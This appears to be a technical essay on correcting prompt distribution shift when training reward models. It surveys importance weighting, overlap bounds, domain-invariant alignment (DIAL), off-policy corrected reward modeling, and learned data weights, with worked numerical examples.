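Mutual singularity means that no prompt could come from both distributions. This happens when every deployment prompt begins with the same company instructions and no collected prompt does. Removing the instructions before comparing the prompts fixes this, provided that they don't affect which answers people prefer. In a harder case, the collected prompts are half coding questions in English and half small talk in Spanish, while the deployment prompts are half coding questions in Spanish and half small talk in English. A balance check on topic or language alone would pass, because coding and English each make up 50% of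 both sets, but no collected prompt has the same combination of topic and language as any deployment prompt.

Long transcripts make gaps in support more likely. If each turn has a 1% chance of containing something the collection process couldn't produce, such as output from a new tool, about 40% of 50-turn transcripts will contain at least one such turn. The density ratio fails for those transcripts, but the other 60% can still have ordinary weights. Chen and colleagues state that a single gap makes the two distributions of sequences mutually singular, but their argument applies only to sequences that pass through the gap.

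They also warn against treating missing support as thin overlap with a large variance. Clipping the weights or dividing by their total may then give a stable estimate, but only for the covered prompts. The opposite mistake is to treat rare prompts, such as immigration questions, as entirely missing, which ignores the few labelled ones and reports more uncertainty than necessary.

### Positive probability and finite samples

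If p(x) comes from a language model, every weight is finite and the identity behind importance weighting holds, because the model gives every string a positive probability. One might therefore argue that support is never really missing for text.

A language model fitted to the collected prompts gives every prompt a nonzero probability, because a softmax can't output an exact zero. It would give a Swahili prompt a nonzero probability even if no annotator could ever have received one, so that probability doesn't show that the collection process could have produced the prompt.

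A kind of prompt can have a positive probability under the collection process and still be missing from the dataset. Suppose it makes up 5% of deployment traffic but has a probability of one in 100 million under the collection process, which gives it a weight of 5 million. Only about one in 1,000 datasets of 100,000 prompts would contain even one example. The weighted loss would count these prompts about a thousand times too heavily in that dataset and omit them in the other 999. These errors cancel in the average over all possible datasets, but not in the single dataset a developer has.

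The data also can't show whether the probability of collecting a given kind of prompt is zero or merely tiny. If none of 100,000 independently collected prompts is in Swahili, the 95% upper limit on the Swahili share of the collection process is about 3 in 100,000. If 5% of users write in Swahili, the correct weight could be 1,700, 5 million, or undefined if the share is zero. One can find out by reading how the dataset was built, including its language filters, length limits and dates. For training, the answer makes little difference because the dataset has no Swahili pairs either way.

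### Overlap with many features

Causal inference has the same problem when researchers compare treated and untreated people. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines a standard assumption called strict overlap. It requires each person's probability of treatment, given their recorded features, to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero.

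We can apply this to prompts by mixing equal numbers of collected and deployment prompts and replacing the probability of treatment with c(x), the probability that prompt x came from deployment. With η = 0.01, strict overlap keeps every weight between 1/99 and 99. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this bound on individual prompts also limits how far the two distributions can differ as a whole.

The argument is short. Take any numerical feature g(x). Its average in deployment differs from its average in the collected data by

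E_q[g] − E_p[g] = E_p[(w − 1)(g − E_p[g])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this difference is at most √(E_p[w²] − 1) times the standard deviation of g in the collected data. If no weight exceeds W, then E_p[w²] = E_q[w] ≤ W, so the difference is at most √(W − 1) standard deviations.

Now take d independent features, each with variance 1 in the collected data, and let g be the weighted sum of them that points along the difference between the two sets of averages. The inequality becomes

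(sum of the squared differences over all d features) ≤ W − 1.

The right-hand side doesn't grow with d, so all the features have to share a fixed budget. The average difference per feature can be at most √((W − 1)/d), which gives the following limits in standard deviations:

| Independent features | No weight above 9 | No weight above 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 768 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
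| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

D'Amour and colleagues also use the lower limit on the weights, so their bound is slightly tighter (√97 instead of √98 when η = 0.01). Staying within the budget doesn't guarantee overlap. They point out that if a single feature is Gaussian in both groups, strict overlap fails unless the two distributions are identical, because the ratio grows without limit in one of the tails.

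The features in a real embedding are correlated, which loosens the bound. If one underlying factor accounts for a fixed share of the total variance however many features there are, the permitted average difference need not shrink as d grows. A second exception occurs when the ratio depends only on a simple summary. If the two sets differ only in their shares of chat and coding, the largest weight is 6 no matter how many other features a developer records. Counting categories relies on this assumption, which is more plausible for two samples from the same product than for a public dataset and a company's logs.

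Dropping features restores overlap but can hide a shift that affects the loss. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same trade-off for treatments, where recording more features makes it more plausible that the treated and untreated groups are comparable but also makes group membership easier to predict.

### Bounds on accuracy

Missing support doesn't prevent a developer from saying anything about deployment. Suppose that 5% of deployment prompts have no counterpart in the dataset and that the reward model's weighted accuracy on the other 95% is 75%. Its accuracy on the uncovered prompts must lie between 0% and 100%, so its overall accuracy lies between

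0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 0% = 71.25%

and

0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 100% = 76.25%.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses the same reasoning to evaluate a decision rule from data logged under a different rule. It splits the answer into a part the data determine and a part they don't, and bounds the second part by the lowest and highest possible outcomes. These limits are called Manski bounds.

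The interval is always as wide as the uncovered share, here 5 percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the sampling error around it. With an effective sample size of 1,000 held-out pairs, a 95% margin on the covered accuracy extends the range to about 68.7–78.8%. With a million, the range shrinks almost to its limit of 71.25–76.25%.

The two common ways of averaging weighted accuracy correspond to different assumptions about the uncovered 5% of deployment prompts. Dividing by the number of pairs gives 71.25%, because the correct importance weights average 0.95. This is equivalent to counting every uncovered pair as wrong. Dividing by the total weight gives 75%, which assumes that the reward model is as accurate on uncovered prompts as on the rest.

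The worst-case accuracy on these prompts is 0%, since even a floor of 50% would be an assumption. In the chat-and-coding example, the unweighted model agreed with coding users only 27% of the time because it had learned the opposite preference from chat users. The Bradley–Terry loss has no upper bound unless the scores are limited. If two scores never differ by more than 2, the loss on a pair lies between 0.13 and 2.13. If 5% of deployment prompts have no counterpart in the collected data, the average loss can then be bounded only to an interval 0.10 wide.

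Khan and colleagues narrow such bounds by assuming that the average outcome changes gradually between similar cases. For a reward model, let a(x) be its expected accuracy on prompt x, and suppose that a(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance between prompts. Then, for every covered prompt x′,

a(x′) − L · distance(x, x′) ≤ a(x) ≤ a(x′) + L · distance(x, x′).

If accuracy is 75% on all covered prompts, every uncovered prompt is 0.2 from the nearest covered one, and L is 0.5, accuracy on the uncovered prompts lies between 65% and 85%. The overall range shrinks to 74.5–75.5%. The covered data can't confirm that L stays at 0.5 on uncovered prompts, so Khan and colleagues recommend reporting the bounds for several values of L. The bounds also depend on the distance measure. An embedding that places a Swahili question next to its English translation will give narrow bounds whether or not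 the reward model judges Swahili responses accurately.

Comparing two reward models is often easier than measuring the accuracy of either one. Suppose a new model is 3 points more accurate than the old one on covered prompts, which make up 95% of the total. If nothing is known about the other 5%, the new model's overall advantage could be anywhere from −2.15 to 7.85 points. But the two models can differ in accuracy only on pairs they rank differently, and finding them requires no labels. If the models disagree on 20% of uncovered pairs, the range narrows to between 1.85 and 3.85 points, so the new model is better overall.

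### Estimating the uncovered share

These bounds require an estimate of how much deployment traffic is uncovered. A developer can find the obvious gaps by comparing the languages, lengths, dates and tools in the two sets of prompts. To look for other gaps, they can embed all the prompts and measure the distance from each deployment prompt to the nearest collected one. Held-out collected prompts, measured the same way against the rest of the dataset, provide a baseline. If only 1% of held-out prompts are beyond some distance, but 6% of deployment prompts are, then roughly 5% of traffic may be uncovered. Near-copies need to stay on the same side of the split, because separating them would shrink the held-out distances and make the baseline too strict.

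Classifier scores provide another estimate. With equal sample sizes, a deployment prompt with c(x) above 0.999 has an estimated weight above 999, and the share of such prompts is worth reporting. Because of the density chasm, we can't tell from the scores how far above 999 the true weight is, or whether it exists. High scores can also come from harmless differences, such as templates. Distances between embeddings can miss a small change in wording that reverses which answer is right. Reading a sample of the prompts flagged by either method will show which ones matter.

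*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a familiar check that tests whether each new case lies inside the convex hull of the old ones, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Predictions for cases outside the hull require extrapolation rather than interpolation between known cases. This check is less suitable for prompt embeddings because it is hard to pass with even a moderate number of features. In a 768-dimensional embedding, almost every new prompt would fall outside the hull, including new prompts from the same collection process.

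A distance between whole distributions doesn't measure coverage. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) constructed two pairs of distributions. The old data covered all the new data in the first pair, though in different proportions, but missed part of it in the second. Weighting can correct only the first pair, yet a standard kernel distance was smaller for the second. They proposed a measure that counts only regions where the old density is below a threshold and no higher than the new one. It was 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

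### Restricting the claim, labelling and extrapolating

The simplest response to a gap is to limit the claim, for example to "75% accuracy on the 95% of traffic that the dataset covers". The narrower claim is accurate, but it can exclude many prompts when the two sets have little in common. D'Amour and colleagues proved that the share of prompts with c(x) between 0.1 and 0.9 is at most (1 − A)/0.1, where A is the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling the two sets apart. If A is 99%, keeping only prompts with weights between 1/9 and 9 leaves at most 10% of the mixed sample.

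A developer can also limit how the assistant uses the reward model. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) studied systems that learn which action to take from logs in which some actions never appear. It compared removing those actions, predicting their rewards and restricting the decision rules that the system can learn. It favoured the last approach, partly because this gives explicit control over risk. Developers can't restrict what users type, but they can use best-of-n selection only on prompts that the collected data covers. They can send other prompts to human reviewers or answer them with the assistant's first response.

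Of these options, only collecting new labels supplies the missing information. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues tried new actions only where the logs had no examples and relied on the logs everywhere else. For a reward model, this means taking a random sample of the uncovered deployment prompts, generating pairs of responses with the current assistant, and labelling those pairs.

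Evaluation needs few labels from the uncovered prompts because they are a small share of traffic. With 400 labelled pairs, the 95% margin of error for accuracy on the uncovered prompts is at most about 5 points. Because these prompts make up 5% of traffic, they then add at most about a quarter of a point in either direction to the uncertainty in overall accuracy, compared with an interval 5 points wide without the labels. A random sample of all deployment traffic would need about 8,000 pairs to include 400 uncovered ones.

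Adding labelled pairs to the training set also avoids extreme weights. If 400 new pairs join 10,000 old ones and should have 5% of the total influence, each new pair gets a weight of 1.3. Those 400 pairs may not be enough to teach the reward model what these users prefer, so the developer should keep some of them out of training to check.

If new labels are unavailable, the developer has to rely on extrapolation, which can work well when the network has already learned during pretraining how the new prompts relate to the old ones. The translation experiment described earlier supports this, though it was an easy test. LeVine and colleagues found that the reward model lost a little accuracy on translated prompts, but its confidence matched its accuracy slightly better than on the English originals.

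A developer can test extrapolation on the existing data by withholding one kind of prompt from training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses a similar design, training reward models on general chat and testing them on mathematics and code. It also trains on mathematics and tests on chat and code. The loss on a withheld category is a rough estimate of the loss on a missing one. But the developer can only withhold categories already in the data, and the missing ones may be less like the rest.

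### Aligning features with DIAL

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to improve extrapolation by changing the reward model's features. Their method, DIAL, needs labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain. It trains the network to represent the two domains alike, in the hope that preferences learned on the source will carry over to the target.

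The model, based on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, computes an embedding of each prompt and response and passes it to two small output networks. The reward head produces the usual score. The critic head produces another number, and training pushes its average as far apart as possible between the two domains, subject to a penalty that keeps it from changing too quickly between nearby embeddings. The largest difference that the critic can achieve estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The language model then changes its embeddings to reduce

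Bradley–Terry loss on source pairs + estimated Wasserstein distance between the domains.

Training alternates between the critic and the language model, which have opposing objectives. Wu and Choudhury chose the Wasserstein distance because it remains meaningful when the two distributions do not overlap, a case where density ratios fail.

DIAL was tested in four settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human essay scores.

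| Setting | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Clean to noisy text | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Argument fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL's most impressive results are across languages, where it did as well as a reward model trained on labelled translations, although training on labels in both languages did better, reaching 67.9%. The translations changed both the questions and the answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prompt shift. The gain from ten labelled examples shows that unlabelled data can help when labels are very scarce, but it doesn't involve shift, because those examples came from the same distribution as the test data.

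The essay test comes closest to a serious gap in coverage. The source texts ran roughly 10 to 100 words and the target texts 200 to 600. DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap between source labels and target labels, and a simpler method that added a text-generation loss to source training scored slightly higher, at 0.562. Alignment apparently works best when the two domains express the same content in different forms, as translations do, and much less well when judging the target requires something new.

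Wu and Choudhury support their design with a bound on the target error:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · (Wasserstein distance between the domains),

where K limits how fast the reward can change. But the distance in this bound is between the original prompts and responses, which training can't change. DIAL reduces the distance between their embeddings, and two domains can have identical embeddings while people's preferences in them differ.

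*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that aligning source and target inputs can make a rule learned on the source fail on the target. In its example, each input is a single number x. Source values lie between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 in the upper half of that range. Target values lie between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 in the lower half. The rule "label 1 if x is between −½ and 3/2" is right on both domains. Adding 1 to every source value and subtracting 1 from every target value aligns the domains perfectly, with both distributed identically between 0 and 1, but their labels are now reversed. Any rule that is always right on the aligned source is therefore always wrong on the aligned target. An older bound on target error includes a term for the lowest combined error that any one rule can achieve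 on both domains. Alignment raises that term from 0 to 1 in this example, and a developer without target labels can't observe the change.

Alignment can also select the wrong feature. Johansson and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the dataset of English coding and Spanish small talk. Suppose users want terse answers to coding questions and longer replies in small talk. A reward model could learn that rule, or learn to prefer terse answers in English and longer ones in Spanish. Both rules fit every collected label, and the unlabelled prompts don't favour either one. Topic and language are each split 50–50 in both the collected and the deployment prompts, so a representation that keeps only one of them is perfectly aligned whichever one it keeps. In deployment, where the pairing of topic and language is reversed, the language rule is wrong on every prompt.

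Alignment can also fail when the mix of prompts changes. If coding makes up 10% of the collected prompts and 60% of deployment, perfect alignment has to give at least half of all deployment prompts, all of them about coding, the same features as collected chat prompts. The reward model would then apply chat preferences to them. In Johansson and colleagues' examples with partial overlap, training on the source labels alone often did better than alignment. Importance weighting handles a change in the mix easily because both kinds of prompt are in the dataset, so a developer who wants to use alignment for a new language should first weight the collected prompts so that their topics match deployment.

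A difference in response quality can cause a similar problem. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes a lower bound on the two domains' combined error that rises as alignment improves, if the domains have different proportions of each label. DIAL aligns the embeddings of individual responses, and people rejected half of its source responses. If nearly all the target responses are good, matching the two distributions could push the embeddings of some good responses towards those of rejected ones.

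Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their method, DIAL, can learn a shortcut. Their toy task was to pick the odd item out of five foods. A reward model trained only on source labels performed close to chance on new categories, apparently because it had learned a rule such as "not fruit", while DIAL learned the intended rule. But they note that if the source task is to find a vegetable among fruits and the target task is to find a fruit among vegetables, DIAL could align the two kinds of food and still learn "not fruit", which gives the wrong answer in the target task. They suggest using more varied target data to make this less likely.

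Labelling a small target set is the surest way to find out whether alignment has helped. The developer can train one reward model with alignment and one without, then run both on 400 response pairs from the uncovered prompts. If the models disagree on 80 pairs, annotators need to judge only those 80, because the models agree on the other 320 and are therefore equally accurate on them.

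## Experiments with weighted preference data

A direct test of prompt weighting would train two otherwise identical reward models on the same preference pairs, one with uniform weights and the other with weights w(x) estimated from unlabelled prompts. It would then evaluate both on new pairs from deployment prompts, with responses from the same process and labels from the same kind of annotators as in training. Three recent studies of weighted preference data come close to this design, but none estimates its weights from prompts alone.

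The missing experiment could be small. If the two models rank 10% of the test pairs differently, about 2,000 labelled pairs are enough to detect a 2-point difference in accuracy with 80% power. A researcher would also need to train each model several times, because results vary between runs even with the same importance weights.

### Known ratios for responses

Ackermann and colleagues tested weights on responses. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), keeps the prompts fixed and corrects for the change in responses during reinforcement learning. The experiment went as follows:

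1. Train an assistant to imitate example answers, then have it write two responses to each prompt, for a total of 278,496 pairs.
2. Label each pair with a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which stands in for human judges.
3. Train a reward model on these labels, then train the assistant against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
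4. After 100,000 training samples, compute how much more or less likely the current assistant is than the original one to write each old response. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs, weighted by these ratios.
5. Continue training the assistant against the new reward model, and repeat.

The table gives the share of prompts on which the Skywork model rated the assistant's response higher than the dataset's reference response. Two-round methods use two reward models in turn, and the second is trained on weighted data. DPO is direct preference optimization, and WPO is a weighted version of it.

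| Task and model | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
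| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The 6.9B model used a variant of PPO called GRPO. OCRM beats PPO in every row, by a wider margin on summaries than on chat. It also beat PPO when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the Skywork model as both labeler and judge, with win rates of 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for OCRM with three rounds. On eight A100 GPUs, three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for PPO.

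### How much of the gain came from the weights

The weights in these experiments were so close to uniform that they may explain little of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues first computed the relative density ratio with α = 0.9, which is β = 0.1 in the notation used here, and then flattened the result with η = 0.001. If w is the ordinary ratio for a pair of responses, the final weight is

[w / (0.9 + 0.1w)]^0.001.

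The bracketed term can't exceed 10, so no weight can exceed 10^0.001, or about 1.002. Weights can fall further below 1, but only for responses that the new assistant would almost never write. If the new assistant is e^100 times less likely than the old one to produce a pair, the pair still has a weight of 0.90. Even if the weights were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the effective share of the data would be above 99%.

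Ackermann and colleagues justify η = 0.001 by saying that it roughly replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. Their chat responses have 106 tokens each, so taking the geometric mean over a pair would require an η of 1/212, or about 0.005. The exponent they used is about five times smaller, which makes the weights flatter.

They also tried other values of η on the summarization task, with two rounds and one run per setting. Without the relative ratio, the win rates were 74.3% for η = 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At η = 0.03, the pair in the example above would have a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.90. The weights therefore ranged from almost uniform to strongly uneven, but the win rates showed no trend. If the correction accounted for most of the gain over PPO, one would expect its strength to matter more.

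A likelier source of much of the gain is a second change that OCRM makes. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the assistant close to its starting version. After each retraining, OCRM measures the penalty from the latest assistant instead, which lets the assistant move further from where it began. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately on summaries with Pythia 1B:

| Version | Win rate, one run |
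|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the optimizer and value network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new penalty reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

The new penalty reference accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and three rounds of OCRM. With two rounds, OCRM is only 1.1 points ahead of the version that changes the penalty and keeps the original reward model. OCRM's win rate had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points across the three seeds in the main experiment, so a 1.1-point gap between single runs could easily be chance. The 4.2-point gap after three rounds is more promising, but it also comes from single runs.

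Simply weakening the penalty didn't match OCRM either. PPO improved when Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength, but it never reached OCRM's score.

The ablation lacks a version that retrains the reward model with uniform weights, and retraining might help by itself. An assistant trained against one reward model learns to exploit that model's particular errors, and a second reward model trained on the same pairs may make somewhat different errors. Other researchers have found that ensembles of reward models help for a similar reason. But retraining doesn't always help. A baseline that retrained the reward model on the new assistant's responses, with automatically generated labels, did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons.

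Comparing DPO with WPO is simpler, because they train on the same pairs and WPO only adds weights to the loss. WPO multiplies the loss on each pair by the current assistant's probabilities of writing the two responses. It doesn't divide by the original assistant's probabilities, so its weights aren't density ratios. In the first table, WPO is better than DPO in three rows and worse in the other three, including both chat tasks, so Ackermann and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it consistent.

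The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem on which Ackermann and colleagues used them without flattening. The "responses" were points in a square, the true reward was a bumpy function of position, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, far too small to represent that function. The first reward model was accurate only near the points it had trained on, and the assistant got worse as it moved away from them. Retraining with weights made the reward model accurate around the assistant's new position, and after three rounds the assistant was close to optimal. This agrees with Shimodaira's result that weights help a misspecified model, but the toy problem has only two dimensions and known density ratios, advantages that prompt weighting lacks.

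### Weights estimated from the current loss

When nobody knows the ratio, one option is to estimate it from how the network currently treats each example. This is the idea of dynamic importance weighting, which Fang and others introduced for image classifiers in 2020. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, explain the original method and present a faster one. Both versions allow inputs and labels to shift together, so they need a small labelled set from the target distribution. For each batch, the original method does the following:

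1. Compute the network's current loss on each training example in the batch and on a batch of labelled target examples.
2. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the training losses resemble the target losses.
3. Hold these weights fixed and update the network with the weighted loss.

The method summarizes each example by a single number, which avoids the difficulty of estimating density ratios in many dimensions. The summary also meets the earlier condition for a correct average loss, because examples with the same summary have the same loss by definition.

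In the chat-and-coding example, the reward model has one parameter θ, the score advantage of the longer response. When θ is not zero, each pair has one of two losses, depending on whether the longer response won. The longer response wins 68.5% of the collected pairs and 45.4% of the deployment pairs, so matching the distribution of losses to deployment gives a weight of 0.66 to pairs that the longer response won and 1.73 to the rest. Prompt weights are far more uneven, at 0.44 for chat and 6 for coding, but both sets of weights give the correct value, θ = −0.19. The effective sample size is 80% of the collected pairs with the loss-based weights and 26% with the prompt weights.

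That 80% is misleading because it treats the weights as known. The 45.4% figure has to come from labelled deployment pairs, and in a model this simple, those pairs alone determine the answer. With 100 of them, the standard error of θ would be about 0.20 regardless of the number of collected pairs. The collected data become useful in larger models, which can't learn everything they need from a few target examples.

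Computing weights from the loss also causes a new problem with larger models, because a chat pair and a coding pair with the same loss get the same weight even if only one of them resembles deployment data. The average loss is still right, but the gradients of the two pairs can point in different directions, so the weighted update may differ from the one that deployment data would produce. At the start of training, when the scores are nearly equal, all losses are close to 0.69, so the weights contain almost no information. Fang and colleagues also describe a version that uses a hidden layer of the network instead of the loss. This keeps more detail about each pair but requires estimating the density ratio in more dimensions.

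The 2026 version mainly saves time. The original method solves the matching problem exactly for every batch, even though the next update will change the losses. The new version starts from each example's previous weight and typically takes a single gradient step to improve it. It can also replace kernel mean matching with KLIEP, least-squares fitting or a Wasserstein distance.

Fang and colleagues tested it first on clothing images, using a training set in which half the classes had one-fiftieth as many examples as the rest. Training only on the labelled target set, which had ten images per class, gave 65.6% accuracy. The original dynamic method reached 78.1% and took 23 seconds per epoch, while the faster version with the same matching criterion reached 77.7% and took 7 seconds.

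The ImageNet experiment used a much larger collection of photographs, with 40% of the training labels corrupted and 20,000 correctly labelled images as the target set. Accuracy rose from 57.7% with uniform weights to between 63.3% and 65.9%, depending on the estimator. The original method was too slow to finish. The gain is substantial, but it comes from giving less weight to wrong labels, which prompt weights can't do.

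### Weighted direct preference optimization

Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, brought dynamic weighting to preference data. Their method, IW-DPO, adds weights to the DPO loss. The implicit reward of an assistant trained with DPO is

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the version it started from and β is a scaling constant (unrelated to the β of the relative ratio). The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with this reward, so the experiments are relevant to reward models too. Prompts, responses and labels may all shift, and a developer doesn't have to say which of them did.

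In a poster, Lodkaew and colleagues describe two ways of summarizing a preference pair. IW-DPO-L uses the pair's loss, as in the image experiments, and IW-DPO-R uses the implicit rewards of the two responses. The rewards can distinguish pairs that have the same loss. For example, rewards of 5 and 4 give the same loss as rewards of −2 and −3, because the loss depends only on the difference. Lodkaew and colleagues report that the weights of relevant and irrelevant pairs differed more clearly with IW-DPO-R.

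Both versions need labelled preference pairs from deployment, though far fewer than the training set contains. They also assume that the training data cover the deployment distribution. The three test scenarios meet this condition by construction, since each training set mixes the kind of pair found in deployment with another kind:

| Goal | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful and harmless assistant | Helpful responses, some harmful and some harmless | Helpful, harmless responses |
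| A science assistant | Science-fiction and science prompts | Science |
| An assistant suited to Indian culture | Labels reflecting American and Indian culture | Labels reflecting Indian culture |

Across all scenarios, IW-DPO improved the win rate by about 4% over ordinary DPO. It helped more in the harmlessness and science scenarios than in the cultural one. The choice of density-ratio estimator made no significant difference, which fits the earlier observation that the summary of each pair often matters more than the estimator. Because the summary is only one or two numbers, most estimators should give similar ratios.

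The science scenario is the closest of the three to prompt shift, but probably more than the prompts changes. Its data come from SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. People who answer questions about fictional physics write differently from people who answer questions about real physics, and the voters in the two forums may reward different things. A gain in this scenario could come from the differences in prompts, answers or voters.

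The design also makes the ideal weights unusually simple. If science prompts make up 20% of the training data and all of deployment, the correct prompt weight is 5 for science and 0 for science fiction, which amounts to discarding the science fiction. A topic classifier could do this from the prompts alone, so it would be an important baseline for judging what the labelled pairs add.

Performance fell as the shift became more severe, as the theory of effective sample size predicts. Under the ideal weights, a training set of 10,000 pairs has 2,000 useful pairs if 20% are about science, but only 200 if 2% are. No method of estimating the weights can increase that number. The weights also have to be more accurate when relevant pairs are rare, because even a small weight left on the other 98% would give those pairs most of the influence.

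### Weights learned through training

A density ratio measures how common an example is in deployment, which is only an indirect guide to whether training on it will help. Driss and colleagues instead optimize the weights directly to reduce the final loss. Their experiment with Arena preferences and science, mathematics and coding targets, described earlier, uses metagradients, which are the derivatives of that loss with respect to the weights.

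The calculation is easiest to see for one step of gradient descent. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training pair i, wᵢ its weight and a the learning rate. The parameters change from θ₀ to

θ₁ = θ₀ − a Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ.

If g′ is the gradient of the average loss on the target set at θ₁, the derivative of that loss with respect to wᵢ is

−a g′ · gᵢ.

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the derivative is negative, so a larger weight on pair i would lower the target loss. When they oppose each other, the pair should count for less. Over many steps, a pair also affects how the network responds to later pairs, and the full metagradient includes those effects.

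Differentiating through a whole training run costs a lot, so Driss and colleagues usually divide the run into 10 or 20 segments:

1. Give every pair a weight of 1.
2. Train the reward model for one segment with the current weights.
3. Measure its loss on the labelled target set and differentiate that loss through the segment.
4. Adjust the weights, setting any negative ones to zero, and continue to the next segment.
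5. At the end of the run, restart the reward model from its original parameters, keep the weights and go through the data again.

In the main comparisons, each update moved a weight up or down by 0.1, so a pair needed at least ten updates to drop out of training. Driss and colleagues found that segments of only a step or so made the results much worse, which may explain why some earlier attempts to learn weights failed.

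Without weights, the half-billion-parameter reward model had a loss of 0.663 on held-out STEM pairs, barely below the 0.693 it would get by scoring both responses in every pair equally. It had therefore learned very little about STEM preferences from its 155,577 Arena training pairs. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. For a calibrated model that was equally confident about every pair, these losses would correspond to accuracies of about 62% and 75%.

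The figure of 0.578 reported earlier comes from a separate comparison with data selection methods, which estimate how much each training pair helps on the target and keep only the pairs with the highest estimates. The best of them, TRAK, reached 0.619 when it kept 90% of the pairs. Keeping only 10% gave losses between 1.02 and 1.76, far worse than guessing.

Driss and colleagues found a plausible reason in the selected data: the shorter response had won in 81% of the pairs that one method, TracIn, kept at the 10% level, compared with 40% of all the Arena pairs. A reward model trained on such a selection could learn to prefer short responses in general. Repeating the kept pairs about ten times to equalize the number of training steps may also have contributed. Prompt weights are less likely to create this preference for short responses because they treat all pairs on a prompt alike, although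 they can still change the overall share of pairs that the shorter response won.

### Comparing learned weights with ordinary training on the target

Driss and colleagues tested whether labelled target pairs are more useful for training or for guiding the weights. They started with 33,000 Arena pairs and varied the number of STEM pairs. They either added all the STEM pairs to the training data, used all of them to guide the weights, or split them, using 250 to guide the weights and the rest for training. The split gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM pairs tested. So a few hundred labelled pairs can be more useful for guiding the weights than as extra training data, at least when the rest of the data is mixed in quality.

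Finding the weights can also take a lot of compute. On a set of 77,000 Arena pairs, the method needed about 58 GPU-hours to reach a lower loss than any selection method could with the same compute or less. To spread this compute over several models, Driss and colleagues learned the weights with the half-billion-parameter model and used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch. The weighted models did better than the unweighted ones at every size. This partly answers the concern that weights might matter only for small networks, though a single epoch leaves little time for their effect to fade.

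They also trained a simple formula that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of its prompt and two responses. It has 4,609 parameters, works on pairs outside its training data, and did about as well as using a separate weight for each pair. After training the formula on 45,000 Arena pairs and 5,000 STEM pairs, they applied it to the full Arena dataset, where it again helped at every model size. Fitting the same formula to the prompt embedding alone would show how much of the gain depends on the prompts.

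### What the learned weights correct

In the STEM experiment, the prompts, responses and annotators all differ from Arena's, and learned weights can respond to all of these differences. When Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the weights of those pairs fell during optimization. A density ratio on prompts would have kept them at full weight if their prompts had been ordinary.

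Another target that Driss and colleagues used, the Expert set, is closer to pure prompt shift. It consists of Arena preferences on sophisticated, specialized prompts, which make up about 5.5% of the platform's data. These prompts are harder than average, but the labels still come from Arena's own users. Learned weights lowered the test loss at every training set size tested. With the full dataset, the test loss fell during the first few updates, then rose as the weights began to overfit the 3,000 target pairs. The test set has only 547 pairs, so small differences between models would be hard to measure.

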